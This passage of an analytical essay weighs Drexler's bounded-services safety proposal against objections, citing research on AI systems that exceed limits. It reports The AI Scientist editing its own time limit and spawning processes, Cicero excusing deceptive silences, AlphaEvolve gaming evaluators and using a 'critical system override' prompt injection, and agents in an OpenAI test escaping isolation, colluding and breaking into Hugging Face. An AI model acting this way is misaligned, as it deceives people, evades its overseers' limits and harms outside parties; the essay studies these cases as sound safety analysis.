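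These results support one part of Drexler's argument, that a system has less incentive to pursue distant effects that earn no reward. The evidence is small in scale, since both language-model settings had only two steps. The one-step hack corresponds to the low-effort shortcut in the table, and a shorter horizon won't remove it.

### Limits that a system can change

The model cannot edit MONA's horizon, which is part of the training algorithm, but other limits are easier to change. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that automates machine-learning research by proposing ideas, writing and running code, and writing papers on the results. The researchers limited how long its experiments could run. In some cases, when an experiment ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of trying to make the experiment faster.

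The limit was meant to bound the system's work, but the system could change it. Other resources had no effective limit. In one run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and the number of running processes grew until somebody intervened. In another, it saved a copy of the model being trained after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. *The AI Scientist* recommends running such systems in a container, an isolated environment with its own restrictions, and limiting their storage and internet access. It also reports a benefit of the loose setup. The researchers had forgotten to create a folder for results, and the system corrected this in every successful run.

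*CodeScientist* (2025) describes a similar system that runs each experiment in a container. The container stops the experiment after 7,200 seconds and keeps any files it has saved. Because the time limit is set outside the experiment's code, the system can't extend it by rewriting that code.

A hard time limit doesn't determine how the system saves time. The instructions in *CodeScientist* tell it to use less data without changing the experiment's method. They also warn against a common error, writing code that fakes a procedure when the model isn't sure how to implement it. A faked experiment would probably finish well within the two-hour limit.

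A cost term in the objective needs the same protection, because it is another number the system could tamper with. If the exotic plan in the table could reset the meter from 40 to 0, its net score would return to 1.00 and it would win.

None of this refutes Drexler, because the researchers had not trained The AI Scientist to economize on time. Drexler recommends controls at a system's boundaries, such as withholding information the task doesn't require and keeping what a system learns separate from performing each task. A component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it communicates with the others. These controls work by removing options, so their strength doesn't depend on the system's preferences.

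### Measuring side effects before charging for them

Time is easy to measure, but side effects are harder to penalize because someone must first decide which effects count and what to compare them with, and then find a way to predict or measure them.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general definition of low impact so that designers would not have to list harms one by one. They wanted to keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if somebody gave it a simple or dangerous goal. They also discussed how to allow the intended effect, since a system that does nothing has the lowest impact. Drexler cites their proposal as an example of what he has in mind.

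The cauldron example shows why side effects are hard to define. Suppose Mickey penalizes the broom for every difference in the workshop before and after the task. He has to exempt the full cauldron, since filling it is the task. The fire burning down also counts as a difference, so the broom can reduce its penalty by keeping the fire alight, which nobody asked for. Mickey could instead compare the workshop with how it would have looked if the broom had done nothing. That solves the problem with the fire, but the penalty then depends on a prediction about something that didn't happen.

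*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of work on this approach, calls it promising but finds many theoretical and practical problems in both defining and implementing low impact. It also warns researchers against simplifying the problem so much that they assume away the hard part.

Some quantities that are easy to measure are poor guides to harm. For example, developers often penalize a model's KL divergence from its earlier behavior, but Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is. A slight change in how often a model deletes files could matter more than a large change in its prose style.

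Drexler suggests learning the penalty for side effects from people. Developers could train a model on news, history, law and fiction, along with difficult cases that volunteers invent to fool it, until it predicts which actions and events people would approve of. The model would also predict which side effects people consider significant, so the system could ignore moving dust but avoid causing a flood.

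But predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event, as Drexler acknowledges. An approval model can't reject a plan for flooding the workshop unless somebody has predicted the flood. In the tokamak experiment, a perfect model of the physicists' approval would have helped during training only if the simulator had also predicted the strain on the machine.

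Errors in the charge for side effects don't average out either, because the optimizer's curse applies to drawbacks as well as benefits. The chosen plan's side effects will tend to be worse than estimated. Stronger optimization can therefore reduce the side effects that the charge captures, as Drexler expects, while worsening those it misses whenever neglecting them improves the plan's score.

### Whether narrow training leaves narrow abilities

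Drexler's race car analogy fits many current AI services poorly. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the most capable systems in any domain are general. Developers who want a specialized model usually start with a general model and train it further. A translation service may therefore run on a model that can also write software and plan a route.

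One possible reason is that some narrow skills are hard to learn without broader training. Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial task. The input was a row of 64 bits, plus a few bits that indicated which problem to solve. In each of four simple problems, the network had to determine whether a different group of four bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. In the hard problem, it had to do the same for all 16 of those bits together.

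When the training data included all five problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. When the data included only the hard problem, none of the 40 did, although these networks saw at least as many examples of it. This is probably because a network with broad training first learns the four simple answers and then combines them, which is far easier than learning the 16-bit problem directly. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that many specialized systems don't need such broad training. Self-driving cars, for example, don't have to learn from a large collection of text.

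A developer could also train a broad network and then remove parts of it. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated groups of problems and removed the neurons that mattered least to one group. This often failed to completely remove the skill at the other group, because a little retraining brought some of it back. Results varied a lot between networks.

They then trained a network further on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty on the size of each neuron's connections. Afterwards they could remove more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted one no matter how many neurons they removed. Penalizing connections led optimization to remove the unneeded ones, which is very close to the mechanism Drexler describes.

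It is much less clear whether this works in a large language model. Michaud and colleagues cut down a roughly one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, aiming to keep its ability to predict Python code. Cutting and retraining it took less data than training a small model from scratch, which fits Drexler's remark that extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it anew. But after enough retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The skill was apparently not confined to a separate part of the network. The researchers didn't test what else the smaller models could do, so it is unknown whether the other abilities went away.

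The comparison with a bus assumes that unneeded abilities use substantial resources. Passenger seats add weight to a race car, but skills in a neural network can share the same parameters. Drexler himself gives the example of a Google translation model trained on 12 language pairs. It had no more parameters than a model for a single pair, and it came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models. If the 11 extra pairs need almost no extra parameters, a penalty on model size gives a developer little reason to drop them, though the remaining gap in quality gives some.

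Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities, and much of this depends on which is true. A general model may be a large collection of separate skills, in which case developers should be able to extract a few and leave the rest. Or its intelligence may come from a single method that it applies to everything, and a narrow system as strong as a general one could then be very hard to build.

### Broad knowledge with a narrow task

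Drexler has a second defense, which doesn't require a system to lose any abilities. He expects developers to keep adding world knowledge to translation systems, but the task stays just as narrow. Training rewards good translations, so nobody has to write a formal definition of translation to keep the system on the task.

Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but by 2023 he accepted that language models had departed from this, since one general model could translate, summarize and write code. He took this as evidence that general abilities make it easier to create focused roles, through further training or instructions, and he judged the resulting focus to be flawed but bounded. He was less comfortable about the resources these models use. Developers try to make models smaller and cheaper to run, but more capable models also attract more use, so total resource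 use and influence on the world can grow even as each task becomes more economical.

The newer defense gives a weaker guarantee than the race car analogy, in which a bus stays slow whoever drives it. A general model translating a page can write software as soon as somebody asks, so its safety depends on how reliably training and instructions keep it on the task, and on what its output can affect. For translation, the output is a page of text. Drexler expects many other tasks to work the same way, but he calls it an open question which ones do.

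## Where a domain is known well enough for surprises to be safe

Whether other tasks are as easy to bound as translation depends partly on how well people understand the domain that a system's output affects.

### What makes a domain rich

Yudkowsky expects people to have more trouble keeping a system's strategies in mind when its domain is richer. A domain is rich if people can't search through all its best strategies and its known rules don't firmly exclude surprises.

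Tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as abstract games, which consist only of their rules, are at the simple end of the spectrum. Next is tic-tac-toe between real players, then the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. A real game of tic-tac-toe ranks as richer than an abstract game of Go, even though Go is vastly harder, because the real game includes an opponent, a table and a room.

Designers can sometimes rule out harmful outcomes in a domain without being able to predict its best strategies. In Go, for example, nobody can search through all the good strategies, so it is very hard to predict who will win, but anyone can show that no legal move puts a stone outside the board. Designers who want to prevent harm need firm answers only about harmful events, and don't need to know the winning moves.

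Firm answers are harder to get when a system uses facts that people don't know. Yudkowsky calls this strong uncontainability. A person from the eleventh century, for example, would see no use in a sketch of an air conditioner because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Human psychology may hold many such surprises, since it is complicated and partly unknown, and the tricks already found in it were often unexpected. People in every earlier century lacked laws of nature that were put to use later, and people today may lack some too.

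Chemists, however, have measured the rules of chemical reactions very precisely and know how they follow from the physics of molecules. They can say with confidence that no mixture of ordinary, non-radioactive reagents will turn lead into gold, no matter how clever the person or machine mixing them. A more speculative argument for such limits comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen any sign of alien civilizations. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain, so their absence is weak evidence of a limit on what even the most capable beings can do.

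An engineer can use the chemistry argument because it rules out one result for every possible reaction, without predicting which reaction a clever system will choose. The Fermi argument concerns powers on the scale of galaxies and doesn't show whether a program will fool its evaluator.

### Checking a result instead of foreseeing it

In the strongest form of the services view, a domain is well characterized if engineers have a list of the system's possible actions, know what those actions do, and can check each result before anyone uses it. They don't need to foresee the solutions.

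As before, *R* is the reachable set and *S* is the acceptable set. Let *B* contain every outcome that the designers would reject if they saw how it came about. No unintended solution exists if

*S* ∩ *B* = ∅,

which means that *S* and *B* have no member in common. Designers can get there by showing that the system can't reach anything in *B* at all, and for this they need the full list of actions and effects. Or they can let *R* contain terrible things and make the evaluator strict enough to reject every one of them. Neither route requires them to know the selected solution *s*. Someone who could never finish a hard sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute or two.

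A check can't completely replace the list of actions, because it applies only to finished results, and the search can do damage while it runs. The AI Scientist, for example, filled nearly a terabyte of storage during an experiment.

### Games with and without conversation

AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one. Go players learn to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In a new account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Marc Lanctot says that in DeepMind's London office, the colleague narrating the match stopped for a moment, and people in the room were unsure for the next hour or two where the game was going.

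The move could be safe without anyone foreseeing it because AlphaGo could only choose one of the 361 points on the board, and the rules determine what a stone does there and who wins. The move eventually had effects beyond the board because people chose to learn from it. Professional players now study the corner patterns that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, chose over the traditional ones, and a 2023 study found that human play had improved.

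AlphaGo's search compared only legal moves, so exploiting its hardware was never an option, even though it ran on physical computers in a complex world, as Yudkowsky would point out. A system that writes and runs its own commands doesn't have the protection that this restricted search provided.

A game also becomes richer when its moves include conversation. In Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and then reveal their troop movements at the same time. Meta's program Cicero played the full game in natural language in 2022, and its designers built it to send messages that matched its real plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero often went silent when about to act against a player, because a filter rejected every honest message as bad strategy. On the next turn, it might apologize for not seeing the player's message in time.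 Players often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating.

The troop movements were as easy to list as moves in Go, but the messages were harder to list, and their effects depended on what people would believe. The designers' rule covered statements about plans, so it didn't apply to an excuse for past silence.

People can know what every part does without knowing what the parts can do together. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that combined simulated optical equipment, such as lasers and beam splitters, to search for complicated quantum states of light. He had programmed what every element did. He gave the search two crystals that could each produce a pair of photons in three correlated states, and thought the entanglement could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but a week later the program had found a state with 10.

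Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. The program's arrangement left it undetermined which crystal had produced all the photons, and this gave the state an extra dimension. Krenn and his adviser took several days to recognize a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn hadn't known. Although he understood the elements correctly, he was wrong about *R*. His error did no harm because the program's output was a description of an experiment, which physicists could analyze before anyone built it.

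### A radio made from ten transistors

The possible behaviors of physical hardware are harder to list. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best-scoring candidates, connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and tested every circuit on the real hardware. Circuits scored higher for stronger output and for a frequency that was steadier and closer to the target. Layzell rewarded strong output even when it was only noise, because otherwise the search couldn't get started.

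Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals stayed steady enough during the test, which lasted two thousandths of a second. The experimenters hadn't anticipated interference from the computers, though they had given no credit for frequencies of 60 hertz or less so that a circuit couldn't score with the 50-hertz hum of the electricity supply.

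The short list of actions, based on ten transistors and a set of switches, left out most of what the hardware could do. The output of many non-oscillating circuits rose when a hand came near. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the measuring oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

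The experimenters also couldn't fully explain the circuits that worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. The circuits didn't oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected in the real circuit. Comparing a simulation with the real system is a useful test of how well engineers know a domain. If their best model can't reproduce a solution that works, they don't yet know the effects of the actions behind it. In the fusion experiment, by contrast, the physicists already knew that using the coils in that way would strain the machine.

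The evolved radio lends some support to Yudkowsky's story of a tic-tac-toe player that turns its transistors into a radio. A simple algorithm from over twenty years ago produced it, so finding a use for hardware that nobody had listed doesn't require superhuman intelligence. But the circuit only received signals. Using a transmitter to reach the internet and bribe a bystander would take many more steps, and each would have to raise the score or be part of a plan.

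Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify every way a circuit can interact with its surroundings. This was a limitation for them, since they wanted to study how new senses evolve, but it helps a safety engineer because a search inside a simulator can't use radio waves that nobody programmed. The search can still exploit the simulator's errors, such as the vanishing fireballs in the learned version of Doom.

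Conventional electronics does something similar in real hardware. Digital chips use groups of transistors whose output quickly settles at either high or low, which hides almost everything else a transistor can do. Engineers can therefore partly choose how rich a domain is, by building predictable parts and letting a search combine only those. Bird and Layzell point out that this also gives up the benefits of unconventional design. For example, another evolved circuit, by Adrian Thompson, could tell two tones apart without the timing components a conventional design would need.

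### Mathematical objects and the programs that check them

Mathematics should be the best-characterized domain, since its definitions specify exactly what counts as a solution. Program search has made discoveries there, including FunSearch's record point sets. FunSearch changed a single function of up to 20 lines, while its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight.

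*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. One problem, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, is whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. For a counterexample, AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it.

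Terence Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the first version of the evaluator treated distances as equal if they matched to a high precision, because computers usually round numbers. AlphaEvolve soon placed many of the points in almost the same spot. If four points lie within a millionth of a unit of one another, their distances from any fifth point differ by at most a millionth, so an evaluator with that tolerance treats them as equal.

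The loophole was in the program that stood in for the definition of a solution, not in the definition itself. The team closed it by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that crowding points together made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex had three others at equal distances from it, but none in which every vertex had four.

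Other problems needed similar care:

| Problem | Loophole | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Seven cylinders that all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders exploit rounding errors | The cylinders must touch inside a cube with sides of 100 |
| The largest sofa that fits around a corner | The sofa cuts through a wall between two checked moments | Only parts that provably stay inside the corridor count |
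| Point sets without certain polygons | Points almost coincide or lie almost on a line | Such sets get a score of minus infinity |

The search still found inventive solutions with these protections in place. Under the strict scoring, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 percent of the best possible sofa for the classic corner. For a corridor that turns in three dimensions, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.74 and 1.77 for earlier candidates.

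The polygon problem also shows the limits of Novikov's remark that restricted objects are less prone to reward hacking than code. Some of FunSearch's programs guessed the names of functions in a software library. A plain list of points can't do this, but it can contain points that almost coincide. Restricting the output prevents attacks on the computer, but flaws in the mathematical check still have to be fixed separately.

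A check can also be sound but too narrow. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a square grid while leaving one cell uncovered in each row and column. The team asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for every grid size *n*, but scored it only on perfect squares, such as 2,025 = 45². The result was optimal for every perfect square but unreliable for other sizes, which the evaluator had never tested.

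A formal proof avoids this gap by covering every case at once. For one problem in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, the reasoning system Deep Think derived a proof, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, an AI discovery in mathematics needs either a computer-checkable proof or an expert who certifies the result.

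*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics (2026)* makes an almost pure version of the services argument. Once the checker is correct, the code that proposes solutions can be anything from a fixed pattern to a random search. But mathematicians still have to design scores that reflect the mathematics they care about. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research (2026)* adds that the method applies only to the parts of science that have such evaluators.

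### When the evaluator contains a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the evaluator relied on language models. In one, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model. The model was given the function and told never to reveal it completely, but it sometimes did so while restating a question, for example by writing that it was easy to decide "whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". The best programs ended up being those that tricked the model into this most quickly. The team then allowed only the answers "yes" and "no". This stopped the model from giving the function away, though it still often answered wrongly.

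The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, one of whom always lies, and prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind three doors. The program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. But the strategy earned only $83 on average, because the cheap language models playing the guards made mistakes on complicated questions.

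Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's notes then included a proposal to attack the simulation with a prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. The final version contained the phrase "critical system override" and an instruction for the guard to answer truthfully from then on, and it earned $110 every time. The puzzle is well characterized on paper, and its rules fit in a paragraph, but using language models as the guards added many possible actions that nobody had listed.

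Dharna and colleagues describe the same weakness in Rainbow Teaming, which searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. Many of the prompts it kept instead led the reward model to classify safe answers as unsafe. The team switched to a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder to fool.

### Antennas for glasses

Engineering design lies between mathematics and the evolved radio, because engineers know the governing equations well but need simulations to apply them. In *Antenna Design at a Turning Point*, Mair and Baumgarten (2026) gave a general-purpose AI agent access to an antenna simulator and let it choose its own methods. One task was a tiny antenna for smart glasses that had to radiate efficiently in two Wi-Fi bands. The agent produced three designs, and the researchers tested each one with a commercial simulator that the agent hadn't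 used to design it.

| Design | Goal | Lowest efficiency, 2.4 GHz band | Lowest efficiency, 5–7 GHz band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A simple instruction, later an extra resonance | 63.4% | 46.0% |
| B | At least 40% at every frequency, then at least 50% | 46.4% | 52.1% |
| C | At least 50% at every frequency from the start | 59.6% | 61.4% |

Only design C stayed above 50 percent at every frequency in both simulators. All three designs averaged more than 50 percent in each band, so they would all have passed a check of the averages. We can't learn much about the agents from this comparison, because the designs came from different models with different goals and software versions.

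An earlier run gives better evidence for the value of independent checks. Defects in the first simulator produced misleading results, and the agent offered a plausible explanation for them that would have reassured anyone who relied on it. The second simulator exposed the error because it didn't have those defects.

Two simulators can still leave out the same thing. Mair and Baumgarten simulated their antennas for glasses in free space, without a wearer's head. If the head changes how the antenna behaves, more free-space simulators won't reveal it. Testing a prototype on a person's head would, and it costs little and endangers nobody.

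### Certificates for a docking spacecraft

A certificate can cover all the cases in a stated model, including those that nobody has imagined, while a simulation tests only the cases that somebody runs. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) searched for controllers that steer a spacecraft through the last meter or so of docking. The speed limit is 0.2 meters per second, plus 0.5 meters per second for every meter of distance from the target.

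Each candidate consisted of a controller and a certificate. The certificate is a function *V* that assigns a number to every combination of position and velocity, like the height inside a bowl with the target at the bottom. A checker using exact fractions confirmed three facts:

- Each one-second step multiplies *V* by at most ρ, a number below 1.
- Every state with *V* ≤ *c* obeys the speed limit.
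- Every planned starting state has *V* ≤ *c*.

*V* therefore starts below *c* and can only decrease, so the spacecraft obeys the speed limit at every step. After *n* steps, *V* is at most ρⁿ times its starting value. In one typical design, ρ was 0.772 and the certificate guaranteed docking within 38 steps, by which time *V* is below 0.01 percent of its starting value. The check works the same way whether a language model or a random change produced the design.

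In a related problem, the spacecraft chases a target that tries to escape. The theorem bounds the final distance for every strategy the target could follow with its limited thrust. This is the best available answer to the worry that people can't keep all of an opponent's strategies in mind. Jain and colleagues used the thrust limit, which applies to every strategy, so they didn't have to list the strategies.

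Another experiment tested whether engineers can wait until after a search to check the designs. In 20 runs, an ordinary search ranked docking designs by simulated performance alone. A second search used the same ranking but reserved half of the surviving places for designs with valid certificates.

| Method | Designs checked | Designs certified |
|---|---|---|
| Search by simulated performance, checked afterwards | 10,120 | 0 |
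| Same search with places reserved for certified designs | 10,120 | 515 |
| New certificates sought for controllers from the first search | 9,399 | 2 |

The starting populations contained 144 certified designs, and the first search discarded all of them within its first generation. No one could prove that the designs that looked better in simulation were safe. A check at the end of a strong search may therefore reject every design, which is safe but useless, and puts pressure on engineers to relax the check.

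A missing certificate shows only that the method couldn't prove a design safe, so some of the 10,120 rejected designs may have been safe. For example, the researchers couldn't certify a standard textbook controller, even though it never broke the speed limit in simulation.

A certificate also guarantees only the properties it specifies, and only for the model it describes. The docking model put no limit on thrust. When Jain and colleagues later added a realistic limit, 11 of the 12 designs they tested still had certificates. In another experiment, two designs with valid certificates had the same score on a simplified objective, but one guaranteed docking in 59 steps and the other in 2,896. One of the optimizers also read an archived answer when its sandbox allowed it. The checker could still reject a bad design from that optimizer, but it couldn't determine whether a good one was original.

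### Outputs that people can't judge in advance

Yudkowsky's strongest objection to relying on checks is in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argues that a powerful AI's output takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell from reading it beforehand whether it will do good or harm. He is mainly concerned with outputs powerful enough to change the course of history, but the objection applies to smaller ones too.

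The worry about surprising solutions doesn't apply to a set of points or a formal proof, because nothing about the wider world affects whether the points lie on a line or the proof is valid. It applies only weakly to an antenna, because people can build one and measure it even if they don't understand why its shape works. Trying an air conditioner in one room would likewise have convinced an eleventh-century householder, though Yudkowsky is right that the sketch alone would not have.

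That trial would also have missed the damage that many twentieth-century air conditioners did to the ozone layer when their refrigerants leaked. Testing whether a solution works is usually much easier than testing for off-task effects, which may be distant, delayed or too small to notice until millions of people use the product.

The objection is strongest for tasks whose results affect people or living things in ways that a small trial can't reproduce. A second translator can check a translation against the original, but nobody can check a political speech or an economic reform that way, because its quality depends largely on how people will respond. A newly designed organism might behave well in the laboratory but differently once released, and nobody may be able to recall it. Persuasive text can also influence the person judging it.

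Many tasks lie in between. For the docking controller, engineers can prove the mathematical claims in advance but have to test the model's assumptions on real hardware. Software can run in isolation first, though the tests may miss the inputs that matter. Such checks leave people with a few named assumptions to take on trust, and they can ask how well they know each one.

### How rare unintended solutions are

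The services view needs unforeseen harmful options to be rare in well-characterized domains, and almost nobody has measured how rare they are. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, selected because the behavior was surprising. They don't count the systems that behaved as expected, so the collection can show that such behavior occurs in many fields but not how often. Georgiev and colleagues describe exploits in several of their 67 problems but don't report how many had one. Bird and Layzell give the number of successful runs but say only that "some" circuits worked as radios.

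Thaman's benchmark and the planted exploits of Roth and colleagues produced cheating rates from zero to over half, depending on the model and the exploit. But both studies gave language models file tools and known shortcuts to observe cheating, so their environments don't meet the conditions for a well-characterized domain. The certificate counts in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* come from a domain that nearly meets those conditions, but they are counts of designs the researchers could prove safe, not of unintended solutions.

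Even if a system completes 1,000 independent runs without an unintended solution, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a service that performs a million tasks a day would produce about 3,000 unintended solutions daily. The estimate also applies only to searches of the same strength, because a stronger search may find a flaw in the evaluator that all 1,000 runs missed.

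"Rare" can also describe either the available options or the solutions a search selects. Plans that jam Mickey's float gauge were rare among the broom's options, but a strong search selected one almost every time. The useful figure is the share of selected solutions that are unintended at a stated strength of search.

Researchers could measure that with existing tools. They could run the same search on the same mathematical problems with a rounding evaluator and an exact one, increase the amount of search in steps, and have experts classify every winning solution without knowing which evaluator was used. The same design would work for circuits, with one search in a simulator and another on real hardware. To be relevant to safety, the study would also have to record how much harm each unintended solution could do, since a crowded polygon only wastes a mathematician's afternoon, while a strained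 fusion reactor could break.

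## Narrow tasks in systems connected to each other and to the internet

The docking certificates covered one controller with one job. Drexler's proposal involves thousands of services that call one another, share storage and often reach the internet. Limits that hold for each service may not hold for the whole collection.

### Why Drexler expects limits to carry through a system

Drexler argues that a service can't pass on information it doesn't have. He accepts that a service may infer some information it wasn't given, but he says inference has limits, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics without knowing any language. Other services that depend on it for that information face the same limit, so Drexler writes that controls at boundaries have "transitive effects".

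Drexler also rejects the assumption that a large collection of services would amount to one powerful agent. Theorists often model a rational agent as maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Drexler accepts this model for a single service, though he points out that it requires so little that even a system that never acts fits it. So does a system that acts only once, because it has no chance to be inconsistent. But there is no standard way to merge several agents' utility functions into one, and rational agents can even end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached.

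Several agents also give people options that a single agent doesn't. A client can ask one service for a plan and a competing service to criticize it. A service that is a fixed function, returning an output without learning or adapting, can't negotiate with the others. Drexler thinks people can readily prevent collusion between advanced systems. It helps if the systems differ in knowledge, abilities and roles, and if those that check the work don't remember earlier rounds.

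People could also monitor which services a system calls. A system that organizes food production has good reason to call services for cooking and delivery. Drexler suggests that if it called a service for making neurotoxins, the call might trigger a warning, even if nobody understood how either system worked inside.

He expects "unintended, perverse interactions" among some services to be routine, and thinks developers will learn which arrangements cause them. He considers this an easier problem than confining a general agent that can modify itself.

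### Two harmless services

Suppose a hospital uses two services. A summarizer reads patient records and saves short summaries for doctors in a shared folder. A publisher turns everything in that folder into posts on the hospital's website.

| Service | Can read | Can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | Patient records | Shared folder |
| Publisher | Shared folder | Public website |

Each designer correctly lists everything their service can do. The summarizer can't send anything outside the hospital, and the publisher can't open a patient record, so neither list includes publishing a patient's diagnosis. But when the hospital connects both services to the same folder, the summarizer saves a diagnosis there and the publisher posts it. Neither service exceeds its limits or has any goal that involves leaking records.

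The notation *x* → *y* means that some service can move information from *x* to *y*. The summarizer gives records → folder, and the publisher gives folder → website. Information can travel along any chain of arrows, so together the two services can move information from the records to the website.

Drexler's rule describes the same chains. A limit holds for the whole system only if it breaks every chain. If no service in the system can read patient records, no chain starts from them, and the hospital can add any number of services with the same restriction without creating one. But if only the publisher lacks access, the protection ends as soon as another service puts a record where the publisher can read it.

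Testing the services one at a time would miss this. Ten services require ten separate tests, but they form 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered chains of three. With 1,000 services, there are almost a billion chains of three. Software can quickly trace the arrows in a network that size, so the main difficulty is making sure that somebody has drawn every arrow.

Connected systems can also jointly exceed the resource limit set for each one. If 1,000 services may each use one hour of computing time and can pass unfinished work to one another, they can spend 1,000 hours on a single project.

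### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed these ideas with Drexler over several months, summed up his objections as a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Weak services are hard to combine because many complex tasks don't split neatly. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that work between a service that understands an idea and a service that writes essays.

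Ngo allows that a capable AI might consist of modules, but he objects to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others. Even on the fairly simple tasks of 2019, systems that learned their own internal structure were outperforming systems whose structure people had designed. But if Drexler dropped the requirement, "service" would lose its meaning, because each lobe of a human brain would count as a service, and the combination could still be dangerous in all the usual ways.

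Something also has to direct the services. Ngo argues that a service that could combine the others for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. It would probably also need to keep running for as long as its plans took. He accepts that many services can be naturally short-sighted, but he is much less sure about this one. If it pursued goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them. Limits on those services would then give little protection, because if the system can do almost any task, some combination of its services must be able to do what the directing service wanted done.

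Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the directing service out of bounded services too, which would leave them disagreeing about how well such a system could compete. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had written a detailed summary of Drexler's report and gave Ngo this same answer. He agreed with Ngo that the crux is whether tasks can be decomposed and that services with long-term goals would be dangerous, although people could still monitor which services they called and limit the information each one received.

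Ngo then asked whether a service would seize extra resources if they helped with its bounded task. Shah said it would, but he hoped that within a short enough time limit it could not seize and use very much. Shah did not fully support Drexler's position, since he expected integrated systems to gradually replace collections of services as computing power and data grew.

Ngo writes that companies also face commercial pressure, because they have no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice. A company might then merge its narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

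In 2019, neither side had much evidence about large numbers of capable systems working near one another. Two sets of cybersecurity tests in 2026 accidentally produced some of that evidence.

### OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The objective was narrow because it concerned one program, one weakness and one string. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

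In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI explains that it wanted to give agents a usable computer while controlling their access to the network. Agents could install software through an internal package service, so they didn't have to contact public sites directly. The company intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

The package service connected the agents to each other and to the internet. It did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could leave text where other agents would find it. A previously unknown security flaw in the service also let agents reach the internet. OpenAI had planned for the service to send packages to the agents, but the agents could also send information to the service.

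METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR warns that those tools are often unreliable and that a small part of the activity is missing from the data.

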